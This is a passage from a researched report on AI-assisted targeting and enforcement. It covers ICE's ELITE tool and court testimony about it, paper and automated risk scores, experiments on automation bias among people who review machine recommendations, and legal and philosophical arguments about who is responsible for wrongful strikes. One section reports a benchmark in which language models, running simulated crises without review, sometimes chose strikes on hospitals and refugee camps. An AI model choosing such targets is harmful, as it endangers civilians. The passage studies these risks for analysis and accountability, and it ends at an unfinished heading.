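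The government describes a much smaller role for AI. DHS's inventory entry for the tool, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, says commercial language models extract addresses from criminal records and officers check the results. On this basis, DHS decided the AI was not "high-impact", a category that brings extra safeguards. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 46 DHS systems with the same exemption.

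The entry and the testimony are compatible if the language model only reads documents and ordinary software draws the map. ELITE would then be mostly a searchable database, like much of Maven. But the exemption offers little reassurance, because officers use an address to decide which door to go to, and DHS judged only the AI component, not the whole tool that officers use.

ICE has also used a language model to summarise tips from the public and help staff find urgent ones, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. The agency gave people risk scores too. Its "Hurricane Score" rated from one to five how likely someone awaiting a decision was to abscond. ICE had used the score since 2019 and has now retired it, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

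### The arrests in Oregon

Officers had to describe ELITE under oath in *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, a case about arrests without warrants in Oregon. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that ELITE's map showed people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any past contact with immigration authorities and could include immigrants who had since become citizens. An officer said that, "generally speaking", the leads were "not accurate". Another agent said his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

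In the town of Woodburn, a team checked number plates at an apartment complex that one officer called "target rich". A man got into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, and the team followed it without confirming who was driving. During the arrests, an officer photographed a woman and ran her picture through Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", and a second search returned a different person.

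On 27 February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction. He found that ICE had probably broken the law by arresting people without assessing whether each was likely to escape before officers could get a warrant. The government argued that a January memo had already told agents to make and record that assessment, but the judge doubted that agents were following it.

The judge warned that inaccurate data could lead agents to people who were lawfully in the country, but he ruled on the arrests, and ICE could break the same rule using a paper list. The software led officers to a place with many possible targets, and a quota gave them a reason to hurry once there. The testimony comes from a few officers in one state, so it isn't enough to establish how accurate ELITE is nationally.

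### A gang score on paper

In March 2025 the administration invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans whom it accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua. ICE officers assessed membership with the *Alien Enemy Validation Guide*, a form they filled in by hand, which makes it a useful comparison with automated systems. The guide, which the American Civil Liberties Union filed in court, assigned points to a list of features. Eight points were normally enough to label a person a member. A tattoo that officers associated with the gang counted for four, as did clothing or symbols. Officers were instructed to consult a supervisor and a government lawyer if all the points came from symbols and associations.

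The form used no machine learning, but like Lavender and SKYNET, it showed only how closely a person resembled members of a targeted group. People with no connection to the gang can have the same tattoos, and the guide gave no false alarm rate. Expressing the result as a number also made a series of judgements look like a measurement.

Automation mainly lets governments score more people. If each form took 20 minutes, one full-time officer would need about 170 years to score a million people, so officers had to start with people who had already come to their attention. A computer can apply the same points to everyone in a database overnight. This doesn't require machine learning, as the Xinjiang searches showed. A trained model makes the score harder to understand. A man who receives four points for a tattoo can tell a judge that it honours his mother or his football team, but if a model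 has combined hundreds of features into one score, he may not know which to dispute.

People can dispute a decision only if the procedure lets them, however, and the first people deported under the act had almost no procedure. The government flew more than 130 of them to a prison in El Salvador. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that people facing removal under the act must receive notice and enough time to challenge their removal in court. These deportees had already gone by then, so the form's readability was of little use to them.

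### Foreign students and the speech cases

Press reports in March 2025 described a State Department programme called "Catch and Revoke", which used AI to search student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. No published record shows how many students the software flagged, or how often it wrongly flagged criticism of Israel as support for terrorism.

The policy behind the programme is much better documented because the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association challenged it in court. Fifteen witnesses testified during the nine-day trial, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), which represented them. A Homeland Security official testified that analysts had researched people listed by Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists. At least some of the names therefore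 came from a public blacklist compiled by people.

In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that arresting and deporting students and academics for pro-Palestinian advocacy violated the First Amendment. According to AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* (2026), he found in his order of 22 January 2026 that two cabinet secretaries had acted "intentionally and in concert" to chill protected speech. The order also gave members of the two associations a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court put that part on hold. Both sides have appealed, and the case was still before the First Circuit in August 2026.

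Young ruled on why officials chose these people, not on how they found them. Under his reasoning, even a perfectly accurate search for pro-Palestinian posts would have been unconstitutional.

### Who can sue

Lawsuits produced the deleted messages in Texas, the testimony about ELITE and the gang form. Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous interview because witnesses risk punishment for lying and the other side can question them. But lawsuits require someone with the money and legal standing to bring them. Schott knew that deputies had stopped him, and the woman in Oregon knew that ICE had arrested her, but a driver whom the algorithm flags and nobody stops has no reason to call a lawyer.

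To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists with foreign contacts, couldn't prove that the agency was intercepting their calls. Bilal Abdul Kareem lost his drone case for a similar reason. The government usually holds the evidence such plaintiffs need to establish standing, and if a case proceeds, officials can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold it.

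Agencies can also keep evidence from the courts before any dispute over secrecy arises. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had tried to keep mentions of its licence plate readers out of police reports and court papers, and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing them. CBP also told local authorities in Arizona and Texas to withhold records from the reporters. Travellers can sometimes obtain their own files under privacy law, but they rarely get an explanation. The Brennan Center cites a man on the No Fly List who learned only that "he traveled to a particular country in a particular year".

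Relatives of those killed in the boat strikes face all of these obstacles. More than a year after the campaign began, they are still seeking justice, according to Dominican Republic Post's *More Than A Year Of U.S. Boat Strikes* (2026). WOLA found that most could not tell their stories publicly because criminal groups or repressive governments control the places where they live. The military doesn't name the dead, so a family that sued might first have to prove that their relative was on the boat.

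## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Governments usually answer concerns about targeting software by saying people review its output. The Israeli army says this about Lavender, and DHS says it about ELITE. Leaks and lawsuits seldom show how well reviewers do, because outsiders rarely learn which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers decide which recommendations will be wrong, so they can count how often people follow the wrong ones.

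A reviewer can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice or, when the machine raises no alert, to miss something they should have noticed. Algorithm aversion leads them to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. A good test measures both, since someone who rejected every recommendation would never follow a bad one but would also reject all the correct ones.

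### Spotting enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early test of 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The survey dates from 2022, before chatbots became widely used.

Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features obscured. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. Participants were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested or still in training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of how the adviser was described.

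People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge are overconfident in AI and learn its limits as they gain more. That is plausible, but changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The most knowledgeable people may have judged the advice better or trusted themselves more.

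### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the test for a little course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in rounds with AI advice, and only in the easier ones, where participants could work out the right answer from a guide.

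| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not follow right advice, share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures in the last row account for differences in age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Their 95% ranges are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so they don't overlap.

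It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. More than half of the invited cadets didn't take part, and the two surveys were three years apart. The difference may also reflect how poorly the public did in practice. With only two possible answers, their 52% score is barely better than guessing, and people who can't do a task have little basis for overruling a machine. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

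The 44% figure for rejecting right advice is probably misleading. The paper describes these as cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, so about 519 rounds had advice, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the cadet had no reason to change it. If so, the figure is a poor measure of how often people distrusted good advice.

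Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The descriptions did not indicate accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers made the advice wrong at random under both. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what they were told. An army could raise acceptance in the same way by telling its analysts that a system had passed a test. Israeli officers said that their army dropped most checks on Lavender's lists after a favourable sample check.

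Real accidents can be hard to classify. Crootof cites the USS Vincennes's attack on the Iranian airliner as an example of automation bias, but Kahn and colleagues cite it as algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Both accounts could be right if the ship's equipment gave conflicting information and the crew believed the wrong part of it.

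### A drone simulation with nothing to check

People resisted wrong advice much less in a test that gave them no way to check it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. In each round, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had shown an enemy or civilians. A robot gave a randomly generated opinion, and participants could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile.

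When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72% before the advice to 54% after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41% in the second. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that the target was a civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy, so they seem to have taken the imaginary killing seriously.

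Participants had good reason to change their minds if they believed the robot was more accurate than they were. If someone is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time, they should switch when the two disagree, because on those figures their own answer has only a 39% chance of being right. Their mistake was assuming that the robot was competent, when it had offered no evidence of this and had warned that it could be wrong. They also couldn't learn from experience, because nobody told them which answers had been correct. Analysts who approve air strikes may have the same problem if they seldom learn who was in the buildings that were hit.

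The aircraft test gave participants a guide to compare with each plane, which may be one reason they resisted wrong advice better than participants in the other experiment. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this.

### Israeli personnel and human advisers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found the opposite of automation bias among people much closer to the job. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was greatest when a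 strike threatened heavy civilian harm.

The sample makes this the most relevant experiment for armies, but a preference for one source over another doesn't show that officers catch errors. If officers approved 85% of strikes based on human intelligence and 80% of those based on software, they would show algorithm aversion but could still approve most of the software's mistakes. The result is evidence against the common assumption that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine, though Shereshevsky warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

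Human advisers can be just as persuasive as artificial ones. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 49% of cadets with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their choice. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again.

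The dilemma had no correct answer, and no group reconsidered without advice, so the study can't show how many errors advice causes. But it gives little reason to think that replacing software with a human adviser would make a reviewer more independent. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that people may not consider a decision-support system's data at all.

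### Narrowing the choices

Software can also influence a decision by removing options. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, the software left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, it never removed the right action. In the last, every action led to a crash, and the researchers then asked participants how responsible they felt.

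Participants with only one option felt less responsible than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Accuracy also improved only when a single option remained. Participants in every group held the system's developer responsible to a similar degree.

The gain in accuracy depended on the software always being right. Participants given a single option rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions, so they would probably have approved most wrong actions too. They had little reason to reject anything, though, because doing nothing could not resolve the emergency.

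The result for two options matters more for target selection, because a commander who chooses between two targets may feel fully responsible without knowing what the software left out. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI-assisted work can narrow the options long before a commander realises there was a choice. The essay attributes this to institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty over deliberation.

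Experiments in which people accept or reject a single recommendation can't detect missed alerts. The West Point study didn't measure them either, because participants could only correct an answer after receiving advice. In Minab, the people who approved the strike apparently never saw the analyst's note about the school, so even a reviewer good at rejecting wrong advice might not have prevented the strike.

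### Language models that choose targets

The harm caused by poor review also depends on how bad the advice is. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how often language models choose unlawful or harmful targets when nobody reviews their decisions. In each simulation, a single model played six invented countries in a 14-turn crisis. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to strikes. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use sites such as railway stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

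Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 for each model, and set them in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Such strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Llama 3.1 was clearly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 to attack a civilian target at least once. The difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 could be due to chance, and the region had little effect on attacks on civilian targets.

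Each simulation involved 252 choices, so Llama 3.1 attacked civilian targets in about 1.4% of them. Choosing at random would have produced about 42 such strikes per simulation. The models therefore mostly avoided civilian targets, but a single strike on a hospital that a reviewer failed to catch could kill hundreds of people.

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a harm score, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, based on civilian deaths in three past attacks on similar places. The average score of the models' strikes on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. If the same happened in real planning, a reviewer who became less careful after a run of reasonable advice would do so as the advice was getting worse.

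Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. No human players took the test for comparison. Drinkall used general-purpose models, not versions adapted for military work, and those models are out of date. OpenAI now offers GPT-6.2 Astra, Google offers Gemini 4, and Meta followed Llama 3.1 with Llama 4. The benchmark also didn't include Claude, the model in Maven when the Iran war began. The results are a poor guide to how the models that armies now use behave, but they are a reason to test those models.

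### Time, workload and explanations

Some evidence suggests that reviewers do better with more time. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants relied more on AI advice under time pressure, and wrong advice appeared to do more harm. But the AI also seemed to reduce the accuracy lost to time pressure, and automation bias was not the main bias in participants' decisions.

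Heavy workloads also affect how people review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers. That is about 15 seconds per answer, close to the 20 seconds per target that an Israeli officer reported. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases.

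These workshops were not controlled experiments and didn't measure how many errors the experts missed. Selective checking works only if reviewers know where the software tends to fail. Reviewers who checked only borderline Lavender scores, for example, would not have discovered that a man with a high score had given his phone to his brother.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best-designed explanations make people engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the difference in approval between recommendations from software and those from human intelligence. The abstract describes this result as more thoughtful evaluation, but greater willingness to approve the software's recommendations is an improvement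 only if people also reject more of the wrong ones.

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such methods reduced overreliance on AI. In their own research, however, participants also gave an answer before they heard from the robot, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first may help little if people have no other evidence to consult.

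*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. Adding a second reviewer may therefore help less than it seems if both reviewers have learned from the same software.

None of these studies tested whether people review more carefully when they expect to defend their decisions to someone. Tossell and colleagues asked all their cadets to explain their choices in writing, so they could not compare cadets who had to explain themselves with cadets who did not. This is a serious omission for governments that rely on human review, because they could easily require reviewers to justify each approval.

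### From experiments to a targeting room

Many of these participants were students, cadets or members of the public making hypothetical decisions, which could exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. Trained analysts who know an area well may therefore catch more errors than these participants did.

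Other features of the experiments probably made reviewers perform better than they would at work. Participants in the aircraft test gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst working through a list sees the machine's choice first. The advice was also wrong so often that participants who paid attention had reason to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review finding that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst whose software is right nine times out of ten may therefore stop checking for errors.

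The West Point survey took a typical cadet 12 minutes. None of the cadets were weeks into a war or had a superior demanding more targets.

The results also vary too widely to predict an error rate for real work. Suppose an analyst reviews 60 names a day, six of them wrong, and at first judges all six correctly. An analyst who followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did would give up one of those correct judgements about every two days. At the rate in the second drone simulation, the analyst would give up about four a day.

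An army could measure how often its own analysts wrongly approve targets by secretly adding known non-targets to their lists, then removing those names before anyone plans a strike. The same test could compare analysts who have 20 seconds per name with analysts who have 10 minutes. No army is known to have published such a test.

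## Legal and philosophical arguments about who is responsible

If an analyst approves a wrong name and someone dies, several people have contributed to the death, and each may have an excuse. Philosophers have debated since 2004 whether such cases can leave nobody responsible. They were mostly thinking of autonomous machines, so their arguments need some adjustment for software that only recommends targets.

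A hypothetical strike can help test arguments about who is responsible. A baker near a front line buys a second-hand phone from a man who supplied rockets to an armed group. A company's software scores the phone at 94 out of 100 because most of its records date from the previous owner. An analyst spends 30 seconds on the case, hears a man's voice on the line and recommends a strike. A colonel approves it, and a missile kills the baker and his two sons in their van. The colonel knew from a test that about one in ten names on the list was wrong. The company had warned in its manual that phones change hands. Another database, which would have taken ten minutes to check, showed that the phone had a new owner.

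### How a responsibility gap could arise

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. This principle gives clear answers for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The manufacturer's instructions explain what the machine will do, which transfers control to the user.

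Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which it cannot justly blame anyone.

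Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. His argument has seven steps:

1. People are responsible for a killing only if they had enough control over it.
2. The designers lacked control, because a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
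3. The commander lacked control, because the machine chose its own target.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible.
6. A just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, both out of respect for the dead and so that courts can prosecute crimes.
7. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control but are too young to bear responsibility themselves. He excludes the weapons that existed in 2007 from this argument. He regards them as similar to artillery, where an officer who orders the guns to fire accepts that some shells will miss and is responsible for the result.

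### When a person approves the strike

Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while, though he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster. He also argues that a version of the problem remains if the person relies heavily on a machine. He gives the example of a fighter pilot whose computer marks other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the label is wrong.

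The colonel had control over the strike, since the van would have driven on if he had refused. Sparrow's argument assumes a machine that makes choices for reasons of its own, and a score of 94 isn't such a choice. But the colonel lacked knowledge. For decision-support systems, the debate is therefore mainly about what the people involved knew, what they could have found out and how much time they had.

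Matthias doubts that human checking can solve this. He gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, which remote clinics would use precisely when they had no pathologist to check its results. He adds that supervision is impossible when a machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow. An analyst who sees only a score is in a similar position. But the army in the example, unlike those clinics, had a second database and staff who could consult it, and it chose to work without that check.

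The gap argument is stronger if no available check would have revealed the sale of the phone. In that case, everyone might have acted reasonably even though the baker was killed. Such deaths have always happened in war, for instance when a reliable informant makes a mistake. But software can repeat a mistake across thousands of names, and officers can't question it as they could an informant.

### Commanders and the risks they accept

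Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the claim that commanders lack control over fully autonomous weapons. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which he gave a certain order, and would not happen if he didn't give it. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region therefore controls whether anybody there is at risk of being bombed, but not whether the drone bombs a particular group of soldiers.

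Himmelreich compares this to a killer whose machine randomly kills one of two captives. Being unable to choose which one dies does not excuse the killer. Since commanders may have good intentions, he also describes a mountain-rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger. The climber and a ranger die. The leader may have made the right decision and deserve no blame, but must still explain why the risk was worth taking.

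This reply works well for target lists, where the risk is often measurable. A colonel who approves 100 strikes from a list that is 90% correct should expect about ten mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance of making none is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The colonel can therefore be almost certain that there will be victims like the baker, even though he can't know that the baker will be one of them.

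Himmelreich acknowledges that control is only one condition of responsibility, and that he hasn't established when a commander deserves blame. He also leaves open how the argument works in a large organisation. In the example, whoever decided that 30 seconds per name was enough may bear more responsibility than the colonel.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command offers a way to assign responsibility. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that a harm may be nobody's fault, and that if someone is at fault, designers, manufacturers or regulators can be indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is machines that pose an unacceptable risk.

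### Whether a gap would matter

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to say when one occurs. An engineer who releases a self-driving vehicle without checking it for dangers is clearly to blame if it injures someone, however unpredictable the vehicle is. So is anyone who acts recklessly or maliciously. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone has taken proper care, so the possibility of one gives nobody a reason to be careless. Courts can still punish careless people and make them pay compensation.

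Königs also doubts that a just war requires a responsible person for every death. Whether an army spares civilians doesn't depend on whether there is someone to blame. He argues that the best way to show respect for enemy civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, rejects the view that responsibility gaps are nothing to worry about.

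Königs is convincing about clear cases of carelessness, but he deliberately sets aside harms to which many people contribute, and most targeting involves many people. The analyst followed the time limit, the colonel trusted the analyst, and the company gave a warning. Proper care is also poorly defined for such software. Engineers have long-established standards for bridges, but there is no agreed standard for how long an analyst should spend reviewing a score of 94.

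### Four gaps in one strike

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that participants in the debate have treated several problems as one. The table applies the paper's four gaps to the strike on the baker, with examples and possible remedies.

| Gap | In the strike on the baker | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody deserves blame for a wrong | Each person made a small mistake and has an excuse | A clear standard of care for every role |
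| Moral accountability: people can't explain their own decisions | The analyst doesn't know why the phone scored 94 | A screen that shows which records raised the score, and their dates |
| Public accountability: officials don't explain themselves to a public body | Parliament doesn't know the threshold or the error rate | Inspectors with access to the army's and the company's records |
| Active responsibility: people don't see or fulfil their duty to prevent harm | Engineers regarded resold phones as the army's problem | Training and a duty to test for such errors before use |

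Closing one gap can leave the others open. A better explanation of the score is of little use to an analyst with 30 seconds to read it, and a law that made the company pay would not help her understand the score. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore propose designing the whole system, including its staff and institutions, so that it responds to human reasons and suits human abilities. They outline this approach but don't test it.

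Their account of public accountability also applies to police and immigration agencies. When an agency automates decisions, discretion moves from the officials who deal with people to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. Chicago's police, for example, never obtained a copy of the model that scored people for them.

### Blame for the nearest operator

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that blame may fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest human operator of a complex automated system can take the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology's reputation.

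Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, but managers had ignored earlier trouble with the clogged equipment that started the accident, and designers had built a control room where operators could not see what was happening in the reactor.

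Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police had found that she was streaming a television show at the time, so she bore some blame, but she was the only person criminally charged.

In the strike on the baker, the analyst is the most likely crumple zone. She heard a voice and recommended the strike, while others set the time limit and chose the software. So far, however, the idea that operators will take the blame is mostly a prediction about military AI. No operator is publicly known to have been punished over the Minab school or the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

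Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, sees a different danger, that commanders will use AI as an excuse to stop exercising their own judgement. Some commanders may also feel less responsible, as participants in the delivery-drone experiment did when the software left them only one option. An army could have both problems if its commanders blame the software while its investigators blame the analyst.

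### War crimes and command responsibility

A court may be unable to act even when someone is morally responsible. The table shows the main legal routes and a proposal by Crootof that is not yet law.

| Route | What someone must prove | Main obstacle in the baker's case |
|---|---|---|
| War crime | Intent or, in some courts, recklessness | The colonel believed he was killing a rocket supplier |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish | The analyst probably committed no crime |
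| State responsibility | Breach of an international duty, such as taking feasible precautions | The family has no obvious court in which to sue |
| Suit against the company | Usually that a defect or a missing warning caused the death | Legal protection for military suppliers, and the warning in the manual |
| Crootof's proposal | The state's military action harmed a civilian | States have not agreed to it |

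The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The colonel intended to kill the man with the phone, but he believed that man was a supplier. An honest mistake of this kind normally defeats the charge, even if it was careless.

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard, holding that recklessness, but not mere carelessness, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The UN mission on Iran also relied on recklessness in its finding about the Minab school. A prosecutor would argue that the colonel knew one name in ten was wrong and approved the strike after a 30-second check. The colonel's lawyer would reply that he had a 90% chance of being right and that the law sets no percentage. Much would then depend on whether the colonel knew about the second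 database. If he did and skipped it to save time, he consciously took a risk he could easily have reduced. If nobody had told him it existed, recklessness would be much harder to prove.

Criminal trials also focus on individual attacks. Even if a policy is almost certain to wrongly kill about ten people in every hundred strikes, a prosecutor may not be able to prove that any single strike was reckless.

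Armies can discipline people for conduct that falls short of a war crime. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people. It brought no criminal charges and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

Command responsibility seems better suited to the problem, because it covers commanders who fail to act. A prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over subordinates who committed a crime, that he knew or had reason to know of it, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. For military commanders, the Rome Statute also covers crimes they should have known about.

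The law can punish a commander for negligent supervision only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If an analyst made an honest mistake, there is no crime for which the commander could share responsibility, and the software doesn't count as a subordinate. The result would be different if analysts had knowingly approved civilians as targets and the commander had ignored reports about it. The law therefore often can't punish a commander for negligently supervising a bad procedure.

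### Claims against states and companies

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is found guilty, so the main question is whether the strike broke one of the state's obligations. The army had a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. It skipped a ten-minute check on a phone that might have changed hands, which looks like a breach unless the situation was too urgent to wait.

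Human Rights Watch argues that the legal duty to limit a system's effects begins before any strike. Attackers can limit those effects only if they can anticipate how the system will perform where they use it. An army that fields a poorly tested system therefore can't comply with the law, even if a particular attack harms no civilians. This would put both the decision to buy and deploy the software and an officer's approval of a strike under scrutiny.

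If the army had taken every feasible precaution, there might be no breach. Even if there was a clear breach, the family may get no remedy. Only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice, and the court needs their consent. National courts generally grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war.

After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the victims sued the American government and the makers of the ship's combat system. A US appeals court ruled in 1992 that the law barred such claims over combat in wartime. Iran's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, by contrast, led to a 1996 settlement in which the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

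American suppliers have another defence under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. A company generally avoids liability for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. In the baker's case, the warning about resold phones would protect the company even if it knew that analysts had no time to act on it. Human Rights Watch notes that under the UN's principles on business and human rights, companies should take extra care in war zones, but these principles are not a binding treaty.

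Crootof's proposed system of "war torts" would avoid most of these disputes by requiring states to pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the attack was lawful. The baker's family would not have to prove who made the mistake or how the software worked. States would also have a financial reason to reduce errors, including those for which nobody deserves blame.

The family would still need to prove whose missile hit the van, and the army might cite the score to insist that the baker was a supplier. Payment could also replace an explanation, or make civilian deaths look like an ordinary part of war. Crootof intends the system to work alongside criminal law, which would reduce this danger, but states with powerful air forces have little incentive to accept unlimited liability.

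### Whether machines can improve compliance

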